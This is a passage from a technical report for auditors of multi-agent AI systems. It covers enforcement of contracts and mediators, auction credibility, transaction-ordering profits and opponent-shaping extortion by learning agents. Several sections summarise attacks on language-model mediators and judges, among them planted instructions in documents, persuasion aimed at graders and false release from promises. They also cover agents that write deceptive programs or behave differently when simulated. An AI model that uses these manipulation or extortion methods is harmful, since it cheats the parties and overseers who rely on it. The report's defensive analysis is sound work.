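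In the other design, an outside judge settles disputes and is sometimes wrong. To dispute a trade, the buyer deposits 10, and the seller must either give a refund or deposit 10 as well. Suppose the judge errs 10% of the time. A seller that forced a false dispute would have a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 10, so it would average 8 instead of the 10 it gets from an honest trade. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that this design is fully resilient within its stated limits on deposits and errors. However, it depends on a judge, whose honesty must also be checked.

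### When breaking a promise pays

All the threats and promises so far assume that nobody can break a commitment. In practice, a breach pays when

gain from breach > penalty × chance of enforcement

In the trade, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and the penalty is 3, so the contract works only if the chance of enforcement is above two thirds. If the chance is 50%, the penalty has to exceed 4.

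Large penalties can make up for weak enforcement, but they also hurt honest agents who are penalised by mistake. Suppose a platform catches 10% of breaches and wrongly penalises 2% of honest trades. A breach then raises the chance of a penalty by only 8 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 25 to deter breaches. At that level, an honest agent loses 0.5 per trade on average. If the penalty goes to the other party, that party also has a reason to make false complaints.

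A fixed penalty also fails when cheating occasionally brings a huge gain. Sun and colleagues report that most deployed systems rely on monitoring and penalties, and that one exploit of a mismatch between penalty and gain caused a loss of $20 million. A deposit of 100 deters an agent from cheating for a gain of 2 on each of a thousand ordinary trades, but not from cheating when it handles a payment of 5,000. The platform can require larger deposits when more is at stake, but this ties up more of honest agents' money.

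### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

An adversary in a program equilibrium can show its partner a cooperative program but run a different one, or change the program after the partner has inspected it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a hardware defence called the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Through remote attestation, the hardware produces a signed statement of which code is running there. On one recent family of AI chips, running a model this way slows it by no more than 7%.

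Researchers have attacked these environments through side channels, such as the timing of operations or patterns of memory use, which can leak secrets from the protected area. A cryptographic proof can show that the computation was correct without relying on the hardware, but in 2023 Sun and colleagues put the time this takes at 10 to 20 times the normal running time, for neural networks that were tiny by current standards.

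Attestation also doesn't establish that the inputs are true. Sun and colleagues describe two cars at a junction that run identical programs and obey a shared signal. One owner modifies their car to read "caution" as "fast". In the paper's payoff table, this raises the owner's payoff from 6 to 7 when the other car stops, and a comparison of the programs would find no difference. The auditor should check the code and also trace each input to its source.

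Knowing an agent's code also doesn't always let a partner predict what the agent will do. A reader can check a ten-line trading program, but attestation of a large language model establishes only which model and instructions are running.

### Programs that can cooperate without being identical

Tennenholtz's program defects against anything but an exact copy of itself, so an extra space or a renamed variable ends cooperation. If a market has ten equally common versions of the program, two random agents match only 10% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average, instead of the 3 they would earn if they all ran the same version. An adversary that wants to do damage could break cooperation by persuading some agents to install a harmless update.

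A more flexible program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, rather than wait for each other forever, as long as each can search for long enough. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under the theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, both will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. So, by the theorem, the statement is provable.

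Small changes in a program's wording can reverse the result. By the same theorem, two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting. An auditor should therefore ask for a proof of what a pair of programs will do, not just a description. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides such proofs for every pairing in a library of eight programs. People wrote some of the proofs, an AI system wrote the rest, and proof-checking software verified them all. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cautions that proof-based programs can still be exploited and can depend on how the code is represented.

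Another approach is to simulate the other program. Caspar Oesterheld published a design in 2019 for a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. The 5% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, since the chain ends after about 20 runs on average. Two copies always cooperate. A program that always defects earns 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

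Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that simulation-based programs can reach the full range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's theory if they share a source of random numbers, but not otherwise. An adversary could also write a program that detects when it is being simulated, cooperates then, and defects in the real trade. If an agent publishes its code, adversaries can privately test attacks on it as often as they like.

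Language models can already write programs for this kind of game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that the models' programs included cooperative strategies, strategies that maximised their own payoff, and deceptive strategies. Agents can therefore still be dishonest even when they can read one another's code.

### Proving each action instead of the whole agent

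Nobody can yet prove in general how an LLM agent will behave, but a platform can check its actions one at a time. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which, before each action, an agent must supply a formal proof that the action complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent has no other way to act on what the contract protects, and both parties can use remote attestation to verify the Airlock.

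In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, must choose hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee until the work is done. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. It also blocks an attempt to send the passport to an address planted in an email and an attempt to claim the fee early.

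Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold whatever the agent intends. The proof assumes that the proof checker and the Airlock's software are sound, and that the descriptions of what each tool does are accurate. The system so far covers one agent under one contract.

It also enforces only what the contract says. An agency could spend the whole 2,000 euros on hotels that pay it commission, as long as each is rated 7. An AI model sets those ratings from photos and reviews, so a hotel could raise its rating by buying reviews. Honest contractors also bear a risk, because the agency loses its fee if the consulate refuses the visa, even if the agent did everything right.

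### What contracts leave out

An adversary can exploit a missing contract term without breaking any promise. Suppose a supplier spends 4 on adapting its service for one buyer and expects to be paid 6, but the contract doesn't fix the price. After the supplier spends the money, the buyer offers only 1. Nobody else wants the adapted service, so the supplier accepts and loses 3. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A supplier that foresees this won't adapt its service, even if the adapted service would be worth 10 to the buyer.

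Contracts in ordinary language can cover more situations than formal ones, but the parties may later disagree about what they meant. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests both kinds with language-model agents that need each other's help to cross a board. The agents have eight turns to agree on which squares each will cover for the other. In one version, software turns the agreement into a formal contract, and in another, the conversation itself serves as the contract. An auditor can check how ambiguous such a contract is by giving several judges the same disputed conversation and counting how often they disagree about what it requires.

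*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that make promises in conversation that they have no means to keep, such as promising to follow up later when nothing will cause them to run again. A penalty cannot make such an agent deliver, so the platform should check that an agent has the necessary tools, permissions and funds before others rely on its promise.

An outsider may also be able to cancel a promise. In a simulated workplace chat, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they could. Smaller models made the opposite mistake and kept promises even after the person owed had released them. An adversary could therefore make a competitor's agent miss a delivery by telling it that it no longer has to deliver. It helped to tell the agents that only the person owed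 a promise may release them from it, and to give them a record of each promise's current state. The chats were scripted, so the effect may differ in size in real use.

### Commitment races

When going first is valuable, agents have a reason to commit before they have thought enough. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the division of 10, suppose the responder believes there is a probability p that the proposer has already bound itself to offer only 1. If the responder binds itself to refuse less than 9, it gets 0 with probability p and 9 otherwise. If it doesn't, it gets 1. Binding gives it more on average when 9(1 − p) > 1, or p is below 8/9. So the responder could rationally accept an 80% chance of getting nothing, although this would reduce the two agents' expected total from 10 to 2.

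Agents can also clash without being greedy. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units. One thinks an equal split is fair, and the other thinks it deserves 7 because it did more of the work. If each commits to refusing less than it considers fair, their demands add up to 12 and both get nothing.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such disasters. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have worked out the consequences. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats. He replies that an AI agent could bind itself just by changing its code, and might worry less about its reputation or retaliation. He considers the problem a serious possibility but is not certain that it is a big one.

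*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could avoid the pressure by making its own commitment before predicting the other side's behaviour. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

A platform could instead delay every commitment, for example by publishing them all at once and giving agents an hour to withdraw them before they become binding. This would reveal the demands that add up to 12, but the agents could then compete to be the last to back down. An agent that had already bound itself elsewhere would have an advantage.

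Agents can also try to avoid a clash by renegotiating. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first work out what would happen if each side followed its original plan. If both programs then propose the same outcome that is better for everyone, they adopt it. Otherwise, they follow the original plans. In the division of 10, two agents whose original plans would leave both with nothing might both propose 5 each. But agents may make more extreme demands if they expect renegotiation to resolve a clash, and they still get nothing if their programs propose different improvements.

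Renegotiation programs need to read each other in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterwards, which is more realistic for many agents. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found efficient ways to decide, in some cases, whether a safe improvement exists, but proved that the problem is computationally hard in others.

The simplest remedy is to enforce only contracts that all the affected parties have signed. This would make the responder's vow to refuse less than 9 unenforceable, along with the seller's demand that the buyer dispute a good delivery. Honest agents would lose some useful promises, such as a seller's public guarantee of refunds or a company's binding refusal to pay ransoms. The rule also cannot stop an agent from binding itself on another platform, so the auditor should ask whether participants can use one and whether contracts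 there can depend on events here.

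## Checking the mediator's rules and the mediator itself

A mediator lets agents make conditional commitments without writing their own contracts. But the agents hand their decisions to a third party, so the auditor has to check both the rule the mediator promises to follow and whoever runs the mediator.

### One changed line in the rule

In the trade at the start of the report, the standard mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Suppose someone changes the second instruction to "cooperate", perhaps because it seems kinder. The table shows what A and B then earn if B delegates.

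| A's choice | Mediator defects for a lone delegator | Mediator cooperates for a lone delegator |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |
| Stay out and defect | A earns 1, B earns 1 | A earns 5, B earns 0 |
| Stay out and cooperate | A earns 0, B earns 5 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Under the original rule, A earns 3 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. Under the changed rule, A earns 5 by staying out, so delegating is no better than promising to cooperate unconditionally. When everybody delegates, earnings are the same under both rules, so the auditor should test every combination of agents delegating and staying out.

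### Rules for larger groups

Tennenholtz and the game theorist Dov Monderer developed the general theory. A mediator's rule lists what the mediator will do for each group of agents that might delegate to it. The rule is a mediated equilibrium if no agent can do better by staying out while all the others delegate. In symmetric games, where all agents have the same options and payoffs, some mediated equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff.

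When agents differ, even the best mediator may not achieve the best possible outcome. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, studies agents that choose machines for jobs of different sizes. In one example with two agents, even the best mediated equilibrium has an average delay about 21% above the minimum. A shortfall like this therefore doesn't prove that the mediator's rule is badly written.

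Larger groups also make free-riding easier. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trained mediators alongside learning agents. In one of its games, three agents can each pay 1 into a pot, which doubles before all three share it equally. If all pay, each gains 1. If only two pay, they gain 1/3 each, and the agent who paid nothing gains 4/3.

A mediator that simply maximises its delegators' total will pay for them whenever at least two delegate. One agent then does better by staying out. To prevent this, the mediator must pay in less often when someone is missing. If it does so 75% of the time, the outsider's average gain falls to 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by delegating. In a group of N agents with a pot that grows by a factor g, the highest safe probability when one agent stays out is

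N(g − 1) / (g(N − 1))

For ten agents and a pot that doubles, this is about 56%. Ivanov and colleagues added constraints that led the mediator to learn such a rule by itself. The table shows average rewards, scaled from 0 to 1.

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mediator that maximises the delegators' total | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
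| Mediator that also discourages staying out | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

A mediator could discourage staying out even more strongly by contributing only when everyone delegates. But then an adversary that wants to do damage could end cooperation for the whole group by staying out. In the three-agent game, this would reduce the other two agents' gains from 1 each to 0, whereas under the 75% rule they would still gain 0.25 each.

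Requiring agents to delegate for longer also helps. In a repeated, three-agent version of the game, the constrained mediator's average reward rose from 0.478 to 0.986 when agents had to delegate for ten rounds at a time instead of one. However, an agent that catches its mediator cheating may then have to wait up to ten rounds to leave.

The researchers rewarded these mediators only for their delegators' earnings, so the mediators had no interests of their own. The training also used every agent's true reward, whereas in an open market an agent might misreport its earnings to get a more favourable rule.

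### What coalitions can still do

A mediated equilibrium guarantees only that no agent gains by leaving on its own. A strong mediated equilibrium also guarantees that no group can make all its members better off by leaving together. The standard mediator for two traders passes this test, since no joint plan gives both of them more than 3.

With more agents, the result can depend on how many there are. According to Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, a mediator for n agents in a symmetric game can achieve the best total and deter groups of up to k agents from leaving if n is divisible by 1 × 2 × … × k. Otherwise, such a mediator may not exist. Suppose any two agents can earn 9 as a pair, whatever the others do, and three can earn 12 together. A mediator can give three agents 4 each, but two of them could leave and take 4.5 each. With four agents, it can form two pairs and give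 everyone 4.5, so no pair has a reason to leave.

Even a strong mediated equilibrium may not stop one adversary with several accounts. It rules out only joint departures that benefit every member of the group, and the adversary can gain from a departure that raises its total even if one account loses.

Joint ownership can also defeat a mediator that steers agents by promising payments. In an example from Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast machine, worth 6 to a sole user, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a machine halves its value to each user. To separate them, the mediator promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast machine, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then does best on the fast machine and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other does, so they choose different machines and the mediator never has to pay.

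But an owner of both agents can deliberately put them both on the fast machine. They earn 3 each from the machine and collect the promised 10, for a total of 16 instead of 10. Promises of 1.5 to agent 1 and 4.5 to agent 2 would separate self-interested agents just as well, and the owner would get at most 8.5 by triggering them. The auditor should compare each promised payment with what colluders would lose by triggering it.

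### Who writes the rules

The agents in CoopEval voted on the mediators they had proposed, and each agent could approve any number of proposals. The proposal with the most approvals won, and a random draw settled ties.

Suppose five honest agents all approve a sound rule, and an adversary proposes a flawed one that cooperates even when only one agent delegates. If all five notice the flaw, the adversary needs six accounts to outvote them. If only two notice, the other three approve both rules, so the adversary can win six votes to five with three accounts. In general, the adversary needs more accounts than there are honest agents that notice the flaw. The models in CoopEval often proposed faulty rules, so some might well miss a fault in another agent's proposal.

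Honest agents can still refuse to delegate after losing the vote. Those that recognise that the rule is weak earn 1 instead of 3, while those that trust it may earn 0 and give the adversary 5.

Requiring unanimous approval would stop accomplices from imposing a rule, but it would let a single adversary block every proposal. Some groups would have no mediator even without an attack. Tewolde and colleagues report that in most of their settings for mediators and contracts, at least one proposal received every agent's approval only 70% to 90% of the time. A platform that knows the payoffs can instead check proposals before the vote and reject any rule that rewards staying out.

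A platform that writes the rules itself can still favour one side. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that mediators should also influence which AI agents people deploy, for example by restricting their tools. In one of their examples, two companies' bargaining agents earn 3.90 each. Banning a tool for checking market prices raises their combined earnings from 7.80 to 8.47, but one company then earns 4.62 and the other only 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that designers could require every party to gain. Without that requirement, an operator could choose restrictions that help a business partner and still report a higher total.

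### An auctioneer who invents a rival

A sound rule gives little protection if the mediator gains by breaking it. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. The auctioneer can cheat safely if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. The paper calls an auction credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe way of cheating.

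In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the bids are $100 and $60, so the price should be $60. The auctioneer invents a rival bid of $99 and charges the winner that amount, gaining $39. The winner sees what it would have seen if a real rival had bid $99, and the loser sees only that it lost.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an invented rival cannot raise the price afterwards. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value they can safely bid.

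In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The auctioneer can still invent bids but risks losing the sale. Suppose the last real rival drops out at $60, and the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $100. On average, a fake bid that raises the price by $1 gains the auctioneer about $0.98, but the 1-in-40 chance of losing a $60 sale costs $1.50. If the rival drops out at $40 instead, and the remaining bidder's value is between $40 and $100, the same fake bid gains $0.98 and costs only $0.67. From $50 up, the average loss exceeds the average gain, so an auctioneer that openly sets a minimum price of $50 has no reason to invent bids above it.

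| Auction | Takes one round | Bidding one's true value is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li proved that when only the winner pays and bidders' values are independent, no auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can have all three properties. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that even the best first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller has private information about its own costs, but an ascending auction can still work.

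This kind of cheating happens in practice. Akbarpour and Li note that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids, and they quote an industry newsletter on online advertising auctions in which the auctioneer raises the minimum price after seeing the bids. They also describe a middleman who passes a seller's price to a buyer for a 10% commission. If the seller asks for $100, the middleman can quote $130 and keep the extra $30. Neither side will notice unless they compare prices.

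An auditor can apply the same test to the mediated trade. Suppose A and B both delegate, but A bribes the mediator to defect for A and cooperate for B. B loses its goods and receives nothing. The standard rule never produces this result for an agent that delegated, so B knows that the mediator cheated. Under the changed rule, the mediator could claim that A had not delegated.

The standard rule doesn't expose sabotage, however. A mediator paid by a competitor can defect for both agents, and each will assume that the other defected instead of delegating. Together they lose 4. If each agent signs its decision to delegate and the mediator must show both signatures to both agents, each will know that the other delegated and that the mediator is at fault.

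### Profiting from the order of transactions

Some intermediaries can profit without breaking any rules. Whoever decides the order of transactions on a blockchain can use that power to trade ahead of others and to commit first. The amount an intermediary can gain this way is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

Suppose an automated exchange holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and sets its prices so that the two numbers always multiply to 1,000,000. A buyer who spends $1,000 should receive 9.09 tokens. An intermediary sees the order and puts its own $1,000 purchase first, which raises the price. The buyer now receives only 7.58 tokens. The intermediary then sells its tokens for $1,180, a profit of $180 before fees.

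The buyer can limit the damage by cancelling the purchase if it would receive fewer than 9 tokens. The intermediary can then gain at most about $11 from the same trick. But a strict limit also cancels purchases when the price moves for reasons other than manipulation.

Sun and colleagues use MEV as a warning for designers of cooperative AI. They put the economic incentives in such systems at several million to billions of dollars, which is the money at stake rather than the amount intermediaries have taken by reordering transactions. An AI mediator that receives offers one at a time has a similar opportunity, because it can trade for itself before passing an offer on. The auditor should ask who sees offers early, who sets their order, and whether either can also trade. Collecting offers for a minute and executing them all at one price removes most of the advantage of going first, but makes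 honest traders wait.

### When the mediator is a language model

A mediator often doesn't need to use language. Ivanov and colleagues cite a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that a mediator can implement any mediated equilibrium knowing only which agents have delegated to it. A few lines of ordinary code can do this, leaving an adversary no messages to manipulate. A language model becomes useful when the mediator has to judge the quality of work, settle a dispute or find out what the parties want.

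AI models can be good mediators. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators suggested trade-offs more often than human ones and produced larger joint gains in disputes where there was plenty of room for such gains. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) found that an AI system's errors in inferring people's preferences were 36% smaller than those of human mediators. A dishonest mediator could use the same skill to tell one side how much the other is willing to concede.

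Measures of successful mediation can also hide manipulation. *ProMediate* (2025), which tests AI mediators in negotiations among several parties, uses change in consensus as one of its measures. But consensus may also rise because one party misled the mediator, which then persuaded the others.

There is much more evidence on models that act as judges, and much of it is discouraging. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to flawed answers without changing their substance. All the models it tested were vulnerable and often scored these answers higher. When comparing two answers, they sometimes reversed a correct ranking. Combining several kinds of persuasion made the effect stronger.

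Planted instructions can work even better. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in documents that models processed for industrial tasks. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials overall and in 62.8% of the procurement trials. Instructions to falsify information worked best, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. A mediator that reads invoices or delivery records would face the same kind of attack.

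*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports success rates of 89% to 99% for one attack that a program had optimised against the judge. In another study it covers, the best attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The survey also reports that changing the template for the judge's instructions can shift the judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The auditor therefore has to test the mediator with the exact instructions it will use, and repeat the test whenever they change. The shopping experiments by Bansal and colleagues showed that results for one model are a poor guide to another.

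The survey found that attackers evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. Committees of seven models with different designs reduced attackers' success rate to as little as 10% to 19%. But an adversary with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so a platform that uses a committee should also limit how often a party can resubmit a claim.

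### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public rules and records of who delegated | Less privacy for the agents | The mediator may run different rules |
| Verifiable execution | Special hardware or slow cryptographic proofs | False inputs and planted instructions |
| Several mediators | More fees and delay | Shared faults, collusion and favouritism |
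| Appeal | A second review and a deposit | Agents that cannot afford to appeal |

Verifiable execution, such as remote attestation, stops an operator from secretly replacing the standard rule. It can also stop a mediator from misusing what it learns. Schlegel and Sun describe programs in protected hardware that delete private information after use, so that an auctioneer cannot exploit losing bids later. But verifying a language model does not make it less susceptible to planted instructions.

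Adding mediators helps only if each one usually resists the attack. Suppose seven mediators decide by majority vote and fail independently. If an attack fools each one 30% of the time, it fools the majority about 13% of the time. If it fools each one 65% of the time, it fools the majority 80% of the time, so the committee does worse than a single mediator. Models from the same family are likely to fail together, which makes the committee less useful than these figures suggest.

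If each agent chooses its own mediator, a mediator may be loyal to its clients and still leave the group worse off. In *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators*, Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz studied mediators that each serve only their own clients and examined the resulting loss to society.

An appeal to an equally fallible mediator achieves nothing if the loser always appeals, because the second ruling then decides every case. Suppose instead that the first mediator accepts 10% of false claims, while a more careful reviewer accepts 2% and charges a fee of 5 to whoever loses the appeal. An adversary whose false claim for 3 is rejected has no reason to appeal, because it would have a 2% chance of gaining 3 and a 98% chance of losing 5. An honest victim would have a 98% chance of winning, so it will appeal. The adversary then succeeds only if it fools both the mediator and the reviewer,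 which happens 0.2% of the time if their errors are independent. But the victim must be able to put down 5 to contest a loss of 3, so an adversary does best to target victims that can't afford the fee.

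## Checking whether learning agents can be shaped into being exploited

Contracts and mediators work through rules and records that an auditor can inspect, but opponent shaping requires neither. An agent that learns from experience learns from whoever it deals with, so an adversary can choose moves that teach it to act against its own interests. The agent may end up cooperating with a partner that cheats it, even though nobody has broken a rule or filed a false report.

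### Extortion by a fixed rule

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can claim an unfair share of the gains by following a fixed rule. With the payoffs of the trade at the start of the report, the rule guarantees that

own average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

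whatever the partner does. Each side earns 1 if both always defect, so the equation compares what the two sides gain from dealing with each other. With an extortion factor χ of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner.

The rule sets the extortioner's chance of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. To see why it works, score the extortioner 1 for a round in which it cooperates and 0 for a round in which it defects. Over a long game, its chance of cooperating in the next round minus its score for this round must average zero, because otherwise its rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling. The extortioner chooses the four chances so that this difference is always proportional to

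(own payoff − 1) − χ × (partner's payoff − 1)

This expression must then average zero too, which gives the equation above. The table gives its values for χ = 3, divided by 26 to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff | Expression | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
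| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, a round, and the extortioner earns about 3.73. If the partner always defects, the extortioner soon defects permanently and both earn 1. The partner therefore gains 0.91 a round by cooperating, and the extortioner gains 2.73.

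With a higher extortion factor, the extortioner earns more, but the partner has less reason to cooperate. At a factor of 10, the extortioner earns 4.13 and the partner 1.31. The extortioner's earnings can approach 4.33 but never reach it, because the partner would then earn only 1 and would do just as well by defecting.

Press and Dyson simulated a partner that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own score. Against an extortioner using a factor of 5, the partner ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, but they did prove that the equation still holds if the partner remembers more rounds or changes its strategy quickly. The partner can do better only by refusing to cooperate until the extortioner offers fairer terms, which achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its rule and stopped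 paying attention.

Group statistics hide this kind of exploitation. With an extortion factor of 3 and a partner that now always cooperates, 82% of all moves are cooperative and the pair's combined earnings are 5.64 out of a possible 6.

A related rule lets a player hold the partner's average payoff at any level between 1 and 3, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson point out that the player could vary this level according to an arbitrary feature of the partner's last 1,000 moves, and so train the partner to show that feature. An adversary could use this to teach an agent habits that benefit the adversary in another market.

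### Anticipating what the partner will learn

An extortioner with a fixed rule waits for its partner to adapt. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced a learning method that takes the partner's adaptation into account, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Suppose a stands for the agent's settings, b for its partner's, and R_A and R_B for what each of them earns. A naive learner changes its settings in whatever direction would raise its earnings if b stayed the same:

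a ← a + α × (slope of R_A(a, b) with respect to a)

Here α is the size of the step. LOLA first works out the step that a naive partner would take, then improves its own earnings as they would be after that step:

a ← a + α × (slope of R_A(a, b + Δb) with respect to a)

Δb = β × (slope of R_B(a, b) with respect to b)

The partner's step Δb depends on a, so LOLA takes into account how its own behaviour changes what the partner learns.

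For example, suppose a gift takes 1 from the giver's payoff and adds 4 to the receiver's. The partner gives in a fraction y of rounds, and the agent reciprocates a fraction x of those gifts. The agent's average payoff per round is y(4 − x), and the partner's is y(4x − 1). If x and y are both 0.5, the slope of a naive agent's payoff with respect to x is −0.5, so it reciprocates less. A LOLA agent that expects the partner to learn with a step size β of 0.1 calculates a slope of +0.8 and reciprocates more, because it expects the partner to learn to give more in response.

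Once the partner gives in every round, it has nothing more to learn about giving. The LOLA agent then does best by switching from generosity to extortion, cutting its repayments to a quarter, the lowest rate at which the partner has no reason to give less. The agent earns 3.75 and the partner 0, whereas full repayment would earn them 3 each.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that the outcome depends on how many of the partner's learning steps LOLA anticipates. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did badly. An agent trained to look 20 steps ahead also extorted a new naive learner. An auditor of a system that uses LOLA should therefore ask how many steps it looks ahead, because increasing that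 number looks like a technical improvement but can turn a cooperative agent into an extortionate one.

### Treating the partner's learning as a game

LOLA needs access to its partner's settings and learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that works without the learning rule. It treats the partner's learning as one long game, in which each move is a strategy for a full episode of the prisoner's dilemma. After each episode, the partner updates its strategy and M-FOS chooses again. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total earnings over 100 episodes, so it can accept an early loss when later earnings are likely to make up for it.

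In Lu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The table shows both players' average scores for each pairing. M-MAML is a simpler method that only chooses a good starting strategy, then learns naively from there.

| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
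|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML and a naive learner | −1.25 | −1.28 |
| LOLA and M-MAML | −1.04 | −1.15 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Two M-MAML agents | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |

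Against M-FOS, the naive learner scored −2.14, which is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. A fixed extortion rule could not have pushed a partner that had found its best reply below −2. M-FOS first reciprocated the learner's cooperation. Once the learner had become cooperative enough, M-FOS alternated between extortion and outright defection, so the learner was always adapting to a strategy that M-FOS had just abandoned. When the partner could see M-FOS's next strategy and had time to work out its best reply, M-FOS used something close to Press and Dyson's extortion and scored −0.71.

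These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they somewhat overstate M-FOS's performance. Lu and colleagues trained it with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each match. With one method alone, M-FOS tied with LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02. With the other alone, the naive learner scored −1.69, so the naive learner still did better than under mutual defection. Reporting the better result is reasonable if the question is whether an attack exists, because an adversary would also keep its best attempt, but it gives less evidence of how reliably the attack works.

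Meulemans and colleagues later applied M-FOS's learning rule to a larger neural network that had to estimate its earnings from play. The network defected from the start and failed to shape its partners, but the researchers' own rule succeeded in the same setting. The failure of one shaping method is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

Shapers can also harm each other. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA scored 0.94 against a naive learner by going straight until the learner swerved. Against another LOLA agent, it scored −85.96, which amounts to crashing in about 86% of rounds. Each agent assumed the other was a naive learner and would swerve. An auditor who tests a shaper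 only on naive learners would miss this danger.

M-FOS exploited its partner in the Coin Game using only what had happened in past episodes, without access to the partner's strategy. In this game, two players move around a small grid collecting coins. When one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Two ordinary learners scored 4.25 each, but an ordinary learner paired with M-FOS scored −24.62 while M-FOS scored 44.26.

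### Shaping a language model

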